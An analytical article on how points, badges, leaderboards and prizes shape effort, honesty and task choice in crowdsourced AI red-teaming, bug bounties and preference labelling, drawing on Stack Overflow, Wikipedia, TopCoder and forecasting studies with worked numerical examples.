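# How reputation rankings distort crowdsourced evaluation and red-teaming of AI

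## What reputation rankings are and where AI evaluation uses them

A reputation ranking is a public score, level, badge or place in a list that a platform gives contributors for their recorded activity. Question-and-answer sites, online marketplaces and volunteer encyclopedias have long used them to encourage people to contribute and to help strangers decide whom to trust. Organisations that evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted them too. They invite hundreds or thousands of outsiders to attack a chatbot, report its flaws or compare its answers, and reward them with points, badges, leaderboard places and sometimes prize money.

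These rewards attract people an organiser could not otherwise reach, and those people find real flaws. But the organiser rewards recorded activity, which is only a stand-in for what the organiser needs to learn. If a trivial flaw and a serious one both earn ten points, a contributor who cares about points has a reason to look for trivial ones. A distortion is the gap that a reward creates between what contributors supply and what the organiser needs.

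### Stack Overflow's points, privileges and badges

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that opened in 2008, has one of the most closely studied reputation systems. A user posts a question, others answer it, and readers vote each post up or down. The asker can also mark one answer as accepted. The site turns these votes and acceptances into a public running total for each user, called reputation.

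On Stack Overflow, an upvote earns the post's author ten points. Stack Overflow's *We're Rewarding the Question Askers* (2019) set that value for questions, to match answers, and Wachs, Röseler and colleagues give the same figure in *Good Question!* (2026). An accepted answer earns its author 15 points, according to *Quality-aware skill translation models for expert finding on StackOverflow* (2019). A downvote takes two points from the author. Joel Spolsky, who co-founded the site, explained in *A Dusting of Gamification* (2018), on his blog Joel on Software, that the penalty is small because a downvote is mainly meant to warn readers about a wrong answer. The voter also loses one point, to discourage abuse. Askers can offer a bounty of 50 to 500 of their own points for an answer, as Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues describe in *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (2021).

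These sums are small, but so are most people's totals. The median asker in the sample that Wachs and colleagues studied had 15 points, so a single upvote raised the total by two-thirds. An upvote also moves the post up in the site's search and display order, so more people see it. A study of how upvotes affect their recipients therefore measures the effects of praise and attention together, unless its design separates them.

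Points unlock privileges. Users historically needed 15 points to vote a post up and 125 to vote one down, until Stack Overflow (2025) gave newcomers "free votes" to use before they reached those totals. Public chat rooms required 20 points until Stack Overflow (2026) opened them to every registered user. At the highest levels, users get many of the tools moderators have. According to Stack Overflow's *Community Products roadmap update, November 2025* (2025), the company lowered the barriers because, although they had once helped against spam, they also made newcomers ask or answer something and then wait for votes before taking part in other ways.

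Users earn badges by reaching thresholds. Stack Overflow (2021) counted 95 badges, in bronze, silver and gold, and most depend on a number in the site's database. An asker whose question reaches 1,000 views gets the bronze Popular Question badge. *Signals Matter* (Merchant, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives the thresholds for the silver and gold equivalents as 2,500 and 10,000 views. Some badges are much harder to get, such as Populist, which a user earns by writing a question's top-scoring answer when it has more than double the score of an accepted answer that itself scores above ten. Stack Overflow (2026) congratulated 21 people on earning it that February. A public leaderboard also ranks the contributors themselves. According to *Social Big Data Analytics of Consumer Choices* (2017), it covered users with more than 200 points and showed their weekly rank and change in rank.

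People want these things, according to Spolsky, because they like to know they have helped someone. Merchant and colleagues add that recruiters read the profiles. Spolsky also calls gamification "a very weak force" that can nudge people who are already interested but doesn't work on those who are not. If he is right, a ranking will redirect willing contributors more than it creates new ones, and evaluators have the most reason to worry about that redirection.

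### Three AI activities that use rankings

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system misbehave to find its flaws. At the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas in 2023, some 2,200 people attacked chatbots from nine AI companies. According to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, participants picked their own challenges, from beginner to expert level, and earned points on a leaderboard for each success. Later contests added money. The month-long AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge in spring 2025 had a prize pool of $171,800. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) lists rewards for the total number of successful attacks, for speed and for being first to break a model, with several corresponding leaderboards. Rankings are only one way to motivate testers. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming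 exercises and methods and found that incentives for human testers ranged from fixed payment and prize money to appeals to contribute to AI safety.

The organiser of a red-teaming contest wants to find flaws across every kind of harm that matters, including the dull and difficult ones. This is largely why organisers recruit so widely. Michael Sellitto of the AI company Anthropic told CyberScoop that a firm's own staff cannot red-team at scale and that it needs people with different backgrounds to try different angles. A 2024 pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology accepted any adult US resident, and 457 people enrolled. Yet their task, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), was to produce as many rule-breaking outputs as possible from three models, which a participant could do while covering only a few kinds of harm.

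A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. Software companies ran such programmes long before AI developers did. A researcher submits a report with the steps to reproduce a flaw, and a reviewer decides whether the flaw is real, new and within the programme's scope. Bug bounty platforms often rank researchers publicly by their record of accepted reports. The organiser wants valid reports and as few invalid ones as possible, because someone has to read them all. Researchers choose where to look and when to stop, so the organiser has less control over their attention than in a contest with set challenges.

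Preference data record which of two or more AI answers a person judged better. Developers use them to train models towards answers that people like, and public voting sites use them to rank chatbots. The judges may be paid labellers or unpaid visitors. In both cases the organiser wants sincere judgements, meaning that people read the answers and choose without thinking about what the choice will earn them. Sincerity is hard to check because a click doesn't show whether a labeller really preferred the chosen answer. In red-teaming, by contrast, a reviewer can read the transcript and see whether the chatbot handed over a credit card number. Many projects that collect preferences therefore mix in gold items, which are tasks whose right answer the organiser already knows. These catch carelessness about facts but are much less useful for matters of taste.

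### Ranking the contributors and ranking the models

A contributor leaderboard ranks the people who do the testing or labelling, while a model leaderboard ranks AI models by their test results. Both can invite gaming, but by different people. Testers on a contributor leaderboard gain from easy points, which they might collect by repeating one trick that works or by arranging with friends to approve each other's submissions. Developers gain customers and publicity from a high place on a model leaderboard, and they can tune a model to whatever the judges tend to reward. Volunteers on a site that ranks only chatbots may want a favourite to win, but they have no score of their own to raise, so point-collecting cannot explain how they vote.

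The DEF CON organisers ranked participants publicly and hid the models' names. They also expected their agreements with the companies to keep comparisons between models out of the final report, according to CyberScoop. The 2025 agent contest also hid the models' identities from participants, but the attacks that earned prizes also counted towards each model's attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by all attempts. Any effect the contributor ranking has on participants' choices therefore also affects the models' results. A model's rate can also depend on when it enters the competition. The contest's organisers introduced OpenAI's o3 late, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* cautions that this may have inflated its rate, presumably because participants had by then practised on the other models.

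### Effort, honesty and task selection

Effort is how many attacks, reports or labels contributors submit and how long they keep coming back. It is the easiest outcome to measure, since every platform counts activity, and more of it is usually a gain. But the count can mislead. Stack Overflow reported that about 600 users earned the badge for filling in their profile by pasting the placeholder text into the box, so their profiles were counted as complete but contained no useful information.

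A contribution is honest if it is what it is presented as. An upvote is supposed to be a reader's opinion of a post, but in a voting ring, friends upvote one another's posts whatever the posts contain. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that voting rings were the most frequently mentioned of six kinds of reputation fraud in users' discussions of the site. A labeller who clicks at random to finish more tasks is dishonest in the same sense, and so is a bug hunter who reports a flaw she made up.

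Task selection is contributors' choice of which topics, targets or questions to work on. Merchant and colleagues expect most people to choose "low-hanging fruits" that many readers will find useful, while a few prefer niche and challenging questions. Platform operators use points to influence this choice. Stack Overflow began with equal rewards for questions and answers, but in 2010 it halved the value of an upvote on a question to five points. Stack Overflow's *Important Reputation Rule Changes* (2010) explains that the company wanted to favour good answers, and that a few users had built up sizeable scores by asking hundreds or even thousands of questions. Asking that many questions was within the rules both before and after the change. In 2019 the company restored the value to ten points because it had decided that good questions took skill and deserved equal credit. It also recalculated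 everyone's past votes, and expected about 2.4 million people to gain points.

### Why task selection matters when everyone is honest

The organiser of a crowdsourced evaluation wants to know how a model behaves across all the ways people might misuse it, but the pooled results are only a sample, made up of the attacks that contributors chose to try. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate is an estimate, and that the quantity it estimates is undefined until someone specifies what counts as success, how the harmful requests of interest are distributed and under what conditions the attackers work. Two rates support a conclusion about which model is safer if the underlying quantities are worth comparing and each rate measures its quantity accurately. The researchers compare this to medicine, where nobody would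 call a new treatment better because its two-year survival rate was higher than the old treatment's three-year rate, however many patients took part.

A contributor ranking interferes with the distribution of requests. Suppose attacks fall into *n* topics. Let *w* be the share of all attempts that go to a topic and *p* the share of attempts on that topic that succeed. The overall rate is then

ASR = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

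The success rates *p* depend on the model and on the attackers' skill. The weights *w* depend on what contributors choose to work on, and a points rule can change these weights even if the model stays the same. An invented example with two topics shows the consequence.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of attacks on medical advice | 10% | 20% |
| Success rate of attacks on stereotyping | 40% | 25% |
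| Overall rate, attempts split evenly | 25% | 22.5% |
| Overall rate, nine in ten attempts on medical advice | 13% | 20.5% |

Model B looks safer if the attempts are split evenly, but Model A looks safer if the points draw nine in ten of them to medical advice, even though every attack is genuine in both cases.

Topics differ enough in practice for this to matter. Feffer and colleagues had an AI attacker generate 22,500 attacks under varying instructions and estimated that changing the kind of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the model. Their simulations covered only three kinds of harm and involved no rankings, so they are evidence about how much *p* varies but not about how far points would shift *w*.

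An organiser who records the topic of each attempt can correct some of the distortion by reporting topics separately or by reweighting them to a mix fixed in advance. This works poorly for a topic with only three attempts and not at all for one with none. Feffer and colleagues warn that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed", and the same applies to harms that the rules allowed but that earned too few points to be worth pursuing. Reweighting by topic also doesn't correct for the choices people make within a topic, such as submitting ten variations on one easy attack.

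The sample can overrepresent certain people as well as certain topics. On Stack Overflow, the 0.18% of voters who had earned the top badge for voting cast 38.4% of all votes, according to *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* (2020). If a few badge collectors with unusual tastes supplied that much of a preference dataset, the data would reflect those tastes even if every vote was sincere.

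Formal models can show what a contributor who wants points would do under stated assumptions, but not how many real contributors fit those assumptions. Randomised experiments can isolate the effect of a reward on the people who received it, though often only for a few weeks and on one site. Natural experiments, in which a rule change or accident creates the comparison, and activity logs can cover far more people over years, but they leave room for other causes. The records of AI projects show what ranked contributors did, but not what they would have done unranked.

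## What theory predicts about effort, honesty and choice of task

Economists and computer scientists have long modelled the kind of distortion that a reputation ranking can cause. Their examples are teachers, salespeople, programmers and forecasters, but the models also apply to contributors to an AI evaluation, who have limited hours and several ways to use them.

### Effort moves towards what the organiser can score

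*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to drill the basic skills that the tests cover and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Both could be right, because the payment affects both how much teachers work and what they work on.

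In the model, a worker puts effort *t*₁ into one task and *t*₂ into another, at a personal cost *C*. The employer pays α₁ for each extra unit of effort that shows up in the measure of the first task, and α₂ for the second. A worker who does some of both tasks will add effort to each until the reward for a little more equals the cost of a little more:

α₁ = *C*₁ and α₂ = *C*₂

Here *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the costs of one more unit of effort on each task. If only total effort matters to the worker, so that an hour on either task is equally tiring, then *C*₁ equals *C*₂, and the worker will do both tasks only if α₁ equals α₂. If nobody can measure the second task, α₂ is zero, and the worker will put all their effort into the first task if it carries any positive reward.

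Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that it can be best to pay a fixed wage with no rewards for performance. This requires two further assumptions: that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay and divide it up as the employer asks, and that the job is worthless if the unmeasured task isn't done. Rewarding the measured task would then lead people to spend more time on it at the expense of the essential one. The second assumption seems too strong for most AI evaluations. A red-teaming project that finds many easy flaws and no hard ones still produces useful information, so points might do more good than harm even though they distort effort.

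The argument also weakens if doing one task makes the other easier, because rewarding the measured task then encourages the unmeasured one too. For example, a contributor who learns how a chatbot's filters work by trying simple attacks may later need less time to find a subtle attack.

### A worked example with easy and hard finds

Suppose a contributor has ten hours. An easy find takes half an hour and earns 20 points, while a hard one takes four hours and earns 50.

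| | Easy finds only | Hard finds only |
|---|---|---|
| Points per find | 20 | 50 |
| Points per hour | 40 | 12.5 |
| Finds in ten hours | 20 | 2.5 |
| Points in ten hours | 400 | 125 |

The hard find earns few points for the time it takes, although its total looks generous. To compete, it would have to earn 160 points, so that 2.5 hard finds earn 400. This threshold depends on skill. A contributor who needs only two hours for a hard find could make five in the same time, and would switch at 80 points.

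TopCoder, a platform that runs programming contests, scales its points to difficulty. Boudreau, Helfat and colleagues (2012), in *Field Evidence on Individual Behavior & Performance in Rank-Order Tournaments*, report that the easy, medium and hard problems in a contest most commonly carry 250, 500 and 1,000 points. TopCoder knows its problems before the contest starts, whereas a red-teaming organiser often learns how hard a flaw was to find only after someone has found it.

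Suppose that all twenty easy finds are versions of the same flaw, and that repeats are worth nothing to the organiser. The contributor with 400 points has then supplied one useful find and the contributor with 125 has supplied two and a half, yet the first ranks far higher. Awarding more than 160 points for a hard find would correct the ranking, but then nobody in the example would report the easy flaw.

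Giving no points for repeats works better here. After reporting the easy flaw once, the contributor earns nothing for another version of it, so they spend the remaining nine and a half hours looking for hard flaws, even if each still earns the original 50 points. The organiser gets one easy find and about 2.4 hard ones. However, someone has to recognise the repeats, and contributors now have a reason to disguise them.

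Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to another. An organization evaluating AI could similarly have a ranked crowd look for flaws that software can score, and pay a small team a fixed wage to look for other flaws.

### Why effort rises before a badge and drops after it

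A points system rewards each action as it happens, whereas a badge rewards only the action that crosses a threshold. Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2013), in *Steering User Behavior with Badges*, model a user who repeatedly chooses what to do next. The options on a question-and-answer site might be asking, answering and voting. The researchers add a "life-action", which stands for everything the user does away from the site, so that one model covers both how much people take part and what they do there. In slightly simplified notation, the user's utility is

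*U*(*a*) = Σⱼ *I*ⱼ(*a*)*V*ⱼ + θ Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*U*(*a* + *e*ᵢ) − *g*(*x*, *p*)

- *a* is the user's record so far, meaning the number of actions of each type.
- *I*ⱼ(*a*) equals 1 if that record has earned badge *j* and 0 if it hasn't, and *V*ⱼ is what the badge is worth to its holder at each step.
- *x* is the mix of actions the user chooses now, so *x*ᵢ is the probability that the next action is of type *i*.
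- *e*ᵢ adds one action of type *i* to the record.
- θ is the probability that the user stays for another step instead of leaving for good.
- *p* is the mix the user would choose if there were no badges, and *g* is the cost of departing from it. Anderson and colleagues use the sum of the squared differences between *x* and *p*.

The first term is the value of the badges the user already holds, the second is the expected future value, and the third is the user's discomfort at dividing their actions differently from how they naturally would.

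On a site with one badge, earned by completing a set number of type 1 actions, a user who already has the badge keeps it whatever they do next. The first two terms therefore no longer depend on the choice of *x*. Only the cost *g* does, and it is lowest when *x* equals *p*, so the user goes straight back to the preferred mix. The model doesn't predict that type 1 actions will fall below their preferred level.

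Before the threshold, a type 1 action brings the badge one step closer and other actions leave it where it was. Let *D* be the gain in utility from being one step closer. If the user raises the probability of a type 1 action by *s*, the expected gain is θ*Ds*. If there are two other types of action and the user takes *s* equally from both, the cost is *s*² + *s*²/4 + *s*²/4, or 1.5*s*². The user does best where an extra bit of *s* gains as much as it costs, which gives

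*s* = θ*D*/3

The shift is proportional to *D*, which grows as the badge gets nearer because the user has fewer chances left to leave before earning it. Suppose that type 1 actions normally make up 10% of the mix, θ is 0.9 and the badge is worth 0.1 at each step. The probability of a type 1 action is then 12.6% with four actions to go, 14.7% with three, 17.9% with two and 22.2% with one, and it returns to 10% as soon as the user has the badge. These values are invented, but the acceleration and sudden drop also appear in the researchers' simulation, and broadly in their Stack Overflow logs.

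Two of their findings about where to place badges could help an evaluator. First, the most effective threshold was surprisingly high. In one simulation, a user who would have taken about five of the rewarded actions without a badge responded most to a badge that required 75. Second, badges shifted behaviour more towards actions that users disliked than towards ones they already preferred, which suggests awarding them for work on the types of harm that few testers choose.

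Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not account for quality. A careless vote counts as much toward a voting badge as a careful one. Unlike a badge, a leaderboard place can be lost to someone else, so effort should fall less after a contributor reaches the top ten than after they earn a badge, at least while rivals are close behind.

### How rivals and top prizes affect effort

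In a rank-order contest, what a person earns depends on how many others did better. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) uses a standard model in which each contestant knows their own skill and decides how good an entry to produce. The expected payoff is the value of each prize times the chance of winning it, minus the effort of producing the entry. Skilled people need less effort to produce a better entry.

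The model predicts that an extra rival affects contestants differently depending on their skill. The weakest have almost no chance anyway, so they hardly react. Those in the middle already compete closely with many people of similar skill, and one more makes the effort less worthwhile. The strongest have some lead over the others and work a little harder to keep it. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti found this pattern among 2,775 contestants in 755 TopCoder contests, where the platform randomly assigned people to competition rooms. Most contestants did worse with more rivals, but the most skilled did better.

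People may do worse for reasons the model leaves out. In the earlier TopCoder study, Boudreau, Helfat and colleagues found that coders just below the top made more errors of logic when they faced exceptionally strong rivals. The researchers saw no drop in observable effort and no increase in risk-taking, so pressure seems a likelier explanation than a decision to save energy.

Effort also depends on how an organiser divides the prizes. *Turning Up the Heat* (Fang, Noe and Strack, 2020) models identical contestants for whom each extra unit of effort is at least as hard as the last. In this model, making prizes more unequal always discourages effort, and so does adding contestants. The prize scheme that produces the most effort gives the same prize to everyone except the person who comes last. However, contestants in open crowds are far from identical, and a leaderboard that singled out only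 the last-placed person would give recruiters almost no information about who was good.

Ryvkin and Wu (2026), in *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion*, add disappointment to this kind of contest. Suppose there is a prize of value *d* for everyone above last place and nothing for coming last. Someone who wins the prize with probability *P* gets an expected benefit of

[*P* − *LP*(1 − *P*)]*d*

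where *L* measures how much more losses hurt than equal gains please. If *L* is 1.5 and *P* is 10%, the bracket comes to −0.035. This person would rather stay out, even if competing took no effort. If *P* is 50% it comes to 0.125, and entering is attractive provided the effort costs less than that. On a voluntary platform, then, a ranking might lose some people before they submit anything, and a log of submissions wouldn't show them.

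Economists disagree about how far to generalise from such models. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, argue that theory offers no robust basis, in one-shot contests, for the common claim that unequal ability lowers total effort because the weaker player gives up and the stronger one can relax. In one of their two-player examples, the stronger player's effort equals the ratio of the players' abilities, *r*, and the weaker player's equals 1/*r*. The weaker player cuts back as *r* grows, but total effort, *r* + 1/*r*, is lowest when their abilities are equal. They also note that evidence from sport is mixed, with athletes doing worse against stars in golf and chess and better in sprinting and swimming.

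*Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests* (2025) models organisers who compete for the same pool of contestants, and finds that giving all the prize money to the winner can be each organiser's best choice, whatever the others do. Such a prize attracts highly skilled contestants but may put off less skilled ones. That is a bigger drawback for an evaluator who needs testers from many backgrounds than for one who wants a single brilliant attack.

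### Why contests reward gambles and repeated entries

If only first place is rewarded, coming second is no better than coming last, so a contestant has little to lose by gambling. Nutz and Zhang (2021), in *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, model people who each watch a private result that moves randomly and decide when to stop and keep it. Rewards depend on the rank of the result each person kept, and anyone whose result falls to zero is out. More unequal rewards lead to riskier play. When waiting tends to make results worse, a winner-take-all prize can seriously lower average performance, because people hold out for a lucky rise.

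Yet the same prize always maximises the expected result of the person who comes first, so the best scheme depends on which result the organiser cares about. With ten contestants and a process that drifts neither up nor down, Nutz and Zhang find that an organiser who cares about the fifth-best result should pay the top seven equally. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), which models a leader and a follower who can each make a risky move, finds that winner-takes-all is best only if the organiser's budget is small.

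Submitting several entries is another way to benefit from chance. Suppose the quality of an entry follows a normal distribution and only a contributor's best entry counts. A single entry has about a 16% chance of being more than one standard deviation above the mean. With five independent entries, the chance that at least one is that good rises to 1 − 0.841⁵, or about 58%. The best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. So if producing five entries instead of one lowered their average quality by one standard deviation, the best of the five would still be slightly better, on average, than the single entry.

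*Innovation Contests and Open Innovation* (2012) shows that a firm may gain from having more people work on a problem, even though each works less, because their solutions are more diverse. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) found that extra competitors in 9,661 software contests reduced effort but made an exceptional solution more likely.

The benefit depends on the entries being different. If five entries have a correlation of 0.75 with one another, as five rewordings of one attack might, the expected advantage of the best one falls by half, to 0.58 standard deviations. Contributors therefore have a reason to vary their attempts when a contest counts only the best entry, but to repeat whatever worked when a leaderboard adds up every success. This is a strong reason to check how a contest computes its scores before judging its effects.

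### When honesty wins points and when it loses the prize

Forecasting is a convenient setting for studying honesty, since the event eventually happens or fails to happen and the organiser can score the forecast. A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting one's true belief gives a higher expected score than any other report. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, use the quadratic rule, which is closely related to the Brier score. It pays 1 − (*y* − *x*)², where *y* is the reported probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* expects to score

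1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*y* − *p*)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it lowers the score unless *y* equals *p*. Anyone who wants a high score therefore does best by reporting honestly.

A prize for first place changes this. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she believes has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins whenever it does happen, so her chance of winning rises to 80%. The organiser gets a worse forecast, but the forecaster's expected score falls only from 0.84 to about 0.82.

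Some contestants do choose their entries with rank in mind. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. He later said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, and had searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking one winner can make honesty strictly best in every case. Such a contest has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can report any number between 0 and 1, so some dishonest reports must do as well as the honest one. They instead draw the winner by lottery, with odds that depend on proper scores, which means the best forecaster sometimes loses. They concede that a single large prize is better publicity and cheaper to administer than many small payments.

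Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, used simulations to estimate how much a forecaster gains by distorting forecasts. In a five-question tournament, one forecaster knew the true odds and competed against 30 less accurate rivals. She finished in the top three 13.46% of the time if she was honest, 16.2% if she distorted one forecast in the best way they found, and 17.3% if she distorted two. The difference between the last two figures could be chance, since each comes from 5,000 simulated tournaments. Most of the benefit of distorting a single forecast disappeared once tournaments had about ten questions. A short contest with a few prizes should therefore give people more incentive to distort their answers than a ranking that builds up over hundreds of tasks.

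Even a proper rule can distort task selection. Many platforms use the Brier score as a penalty, where lower is better, and average it over the questions a person chose to answer. An honest forecaster expects a penalty of *q*(1 − *q*) on a question whose true probability is *q*. If her average so far is 0.16, she expects any question with a probability between 20% and 80% to make it worse, even if she knows the probability exactly. She protects her rank by skipping these uncertain questions, which may be the ones the organiser most needs help with.

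When a ranking adds scores up instead of averaging them, forecasters can climb it by answering many questions, even if they contribute no information of their own. Sempere and Lawsen discuss Metaculus, a forecasting site where people generally gain points unless they are both confident and wrong. One of them, who was in the top 50, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by copying the crowd's median forecast on every question. They propose requiring forecasters to answer every question, or scoring questions they skip as if they had entered the crowd's median.

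Competition also discourages people from sharing what they know. One top-ten forecaster told the researchers about commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with prize money, after realising that it was "better for me not to share". A red-teamer with a working attack has a similar reason to keep it secret until the contest closes.

These results apply only partly to AI preference data, where no later event shows which answer was right, so an organiser can't apply a proper scoring rule directly. Peer-prediction scoring is an attempt to solve this problem by rewarding people according to how their answers relate to other people's.

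### Why points might help more than they distort

Status can motivate a great deal of unpaid work at almost no cost to the organiser. Sempere and Lawsen note that forecasters spend "long and mostly unpaid hours" on these platforms and sometimes care deeply about their scores. The badge model allows for such a gain, since some of the extra activity before a threshold replaces time spent off the site (the life-action). Without a ranking, an organiser might get a less distorted sample but from far fewer people, which could easily be worse for finding flaws.

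The desire for status can undermine even a careful prize scheme. A forecaster who enters many tournaments can publicise the one she won and keep quiet about the others, so gambling does little harm to her reputation. Awarding prizes by lottery removes the financial reason to gamble but not this one. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping winners anonymous, though organisers might then have to pay more.

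Points can also be useful feedback. A newcomer to red-teaming may not know which attacks count as serious, and can learn this quickly from their score. Sempere and Lawsen think that even forecasters who mostly follow the crowd may improve rapidly through practice, and that their small adjustments may improve the crowd's forecast. But people learn just as readily from a flawed score, even if they aren't cynical. They may repeat what earned points last time, or those who happened to have point-winning habits may rise to the top, where others copy them.

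### What each model implies for the data

All of these accounts, including the hopeful ones, are consistent with more activity after a platform introduces a ranking. To tell them apart, researchers need to know what contributors stopped doing, who responded, and what happened once contributors could no longer earn the reward.

| Account | What should appear in the data | What would count against it |
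|---|---|---|
| Multitask model | When one task starts to earn more points, people do more of it and less of the unrewarded work that competes for the same hours | Unrewarded work holds steady or grows |
| Badge model | Activity of the rewarded type speeds up near the threshold, then returns to its earlier level | Activity stays high afterwards, or rises just as much before round numbers that carry no badge |
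| Rank-order contests | Extra rivals discourage middling contributors and spur the best; top-heavy prizes bring riskier entries | People of all skill levels respond alike, and entries vary no more under top-heavy prizes |
| Scoring with a prize for first place | Reports become more extreme when few places pay and few questions count | Reports are just as extreme when everyone earns their own proper score |
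| Points as feedback | Quality improves after people see their scores, and stays higher if the reward ends | Quality falls back as soon as the reward ends |

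## Randomised experiments with awards, votes and leaderboards

People who win awards have usually worked hard beforehand, so it is hard to tell from a site's logs whether an award changed what its winner did next. Several researchers have avoided this problem by giving out awards at random. Winners and non-winners then start out alike on average, so a later difference between them comes from either the award or chance.

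### Barnstars for Wikipedia's busiest editors

Wikipedia editors can thank each other by posting a barnstar, an informal award, on the recipient's public user page. In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) took the 144,120 people who had edited the English Wikipedia in the previous 30 days and kept the 1% with the most edits. They excluded anyone who already had a barnstar or held administrative powers, picked 200 editors at random, gave 100 of them a barnstar and followed all 200 for 90 days.

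The median recipient made 60% more article edits than the median non-recipient, relative to each editor's total for the month before. The researchers report medians of 2.94 and 2.21 times that total, which give a 60% difference only if both include the earlier month itself. Subtracting that month leaves 1.94 and 1.21 for the 90 days that followed. An editor who kept up their old pace would have reached 3, so the typical recipient also slowed down, but by less than the typical non-recipient. Of the 19 editors who made no edits afterwards, only five had received a barnstar.

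Twelve recipients also got at least one more barnstar from other editors, compared with two people in the control group, even though these twelve had been no more productive than the other recipients. Their later barnstars therefore seem to be partly a result of the first, which they had received by chance. This should worry any evaluator who uses contributors' standing to decide whose reports to read first.

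Restivo and van de Rijt (2014), in *No praise without effort*, extended the experiment to less active editors, with 200 people from the 96th to 99th percentiles of activity and another 200 from the 91st to 95th. Barnstars increased work only among the top 1%. In the two lower groups they had no significant effect on how much people edited, and recipients were more likely to stop contributing. These people were still among the busiest tenth of active editors, so the result doesn't show how a casual visitor would react. But Restivo and van de Rijt point out that one-off contributors often supply Wikipedia's most reliable material. An award that retains the most active editors but loses less active ones could therefore harm a project more than its edit count suggests.

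### An award for Wikipedia newcomers

Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, got a more encouraging result with beginners. Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, she listed people who had just made their first edits to German-language Wikipedia articles, removed vandals, advertisers and duplicate accounts, and chose 150 of the rest at random for an award called "Edelweiss with Star". Well-known Wikipedians backed the scheme, and the winners' pseudonyms appeared on an official page of the Swiss Wikipedia portal. The award carried no money and was unlikely to help anyone's career, since only the winners knew who was behind their pseudonyms.

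The final sample had 4,007 newcomers, of whom 1,617 had received the award. In the following month, 42% of recipients were active, compared with 35% of the others, so a monthly batch of 150 awards kept about ten more people active. Some of this activity could have been recipients giving thanks for the award, but when Gallus left out the award's page and the editors' own pages, a gap of five percentage points remained. When she counted only edits to articles, 36% of recipients and 32% of the others were active.

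The gap narrowed but lasted for a year. In the first quarter after the award, 52% of recipients and 47% of the others made at least one edit, compared with 26% and 23% in the fourth quarter. The difference in the fifth quarter could easily have been due to chance. The later figures may not reflect the first award alone, because a committee gave some recipients a second or third star in the first two quarters. Gallus calculates that a reader who had given the effect a 10% chance of being real should raise that to about 69% after this single study, and that a few independent replications would raise it a great deal further.

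It isn't clear why newcomers stayed longer after an award but moderately active editors left sooner. Gallus suggests that awards can motivate new members if they convey meaningful appreciation, and an official prize with respected backers may do this better than a barnstar from a stranger. The experiments also differ in language, period and outcome, so the formality of the award is only one possible explanation.

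Gallus avoided counting edits because one person might prepare a whole article and save it once, while another saves every corrected comma. A newcomer who wins an award may also start following Wikipedia's convention of saving less often, so the award could lower the count without reducing the work. The 60% figure for barnstars has the same weakness, since it is a difference in the number of edits and doesn't measure how useful they were.

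### One anonymous upvote on Stack Overflow

An upvote on Stack Overflow is a smaller reward than a prize, but it counts directly towards a reputation ranking. Jiang (2024), in *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions*, tested the effect of one upvote on 12,182 users between August 2023 and January 2024. Each day she identified eligible users whose answer from three days earlier still existed and had at least as many upvotes as downvotes. She randomly assigned half of them to receive an anonymous upvote, which she cast by hand from her own accounts. The upvote added ten points to a user's reputation, a noticeable rise for the median user, who had 51 points and four past answers.

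Within 21 days, 26.1% of the control group had posted another answer, and the upvote raised that share by 4.2 percentage points, or about 16%. After 120 days, 43.2% of the control group had answered again and the difference was still 4.2 points, a relative gain of just under 10%. Since the gap hadn't closed, the upvote doesn't seem to have merely sped up answers that people would have written anyway. Most of the change came from people who wrote one answer and would otherwise have written none.

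The upvote mattered most to users who had some reputation but not much. It raised the chance of answering again by 29% of the baseline among users with 52 to 142 points, and by a statistically insignificant 9% among users with more. This effect would be useful to an AI project that depends on keeping occasional testers, though a single upvote adds proportionally less for someone who already has thousands of points.

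Jiang found no sign that the extra answers were worse. Among the 3,327 people who answered within 21 days, the two groups had almost the same average score, acceptance rate and answer length. But the upvote changed who answered, so the answerers in the two groups may differ in ability, which weakens the comparison. Jiang checked their earlier work and found that the upvoted group had a slightly weaker record and had improved on it slightly more, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

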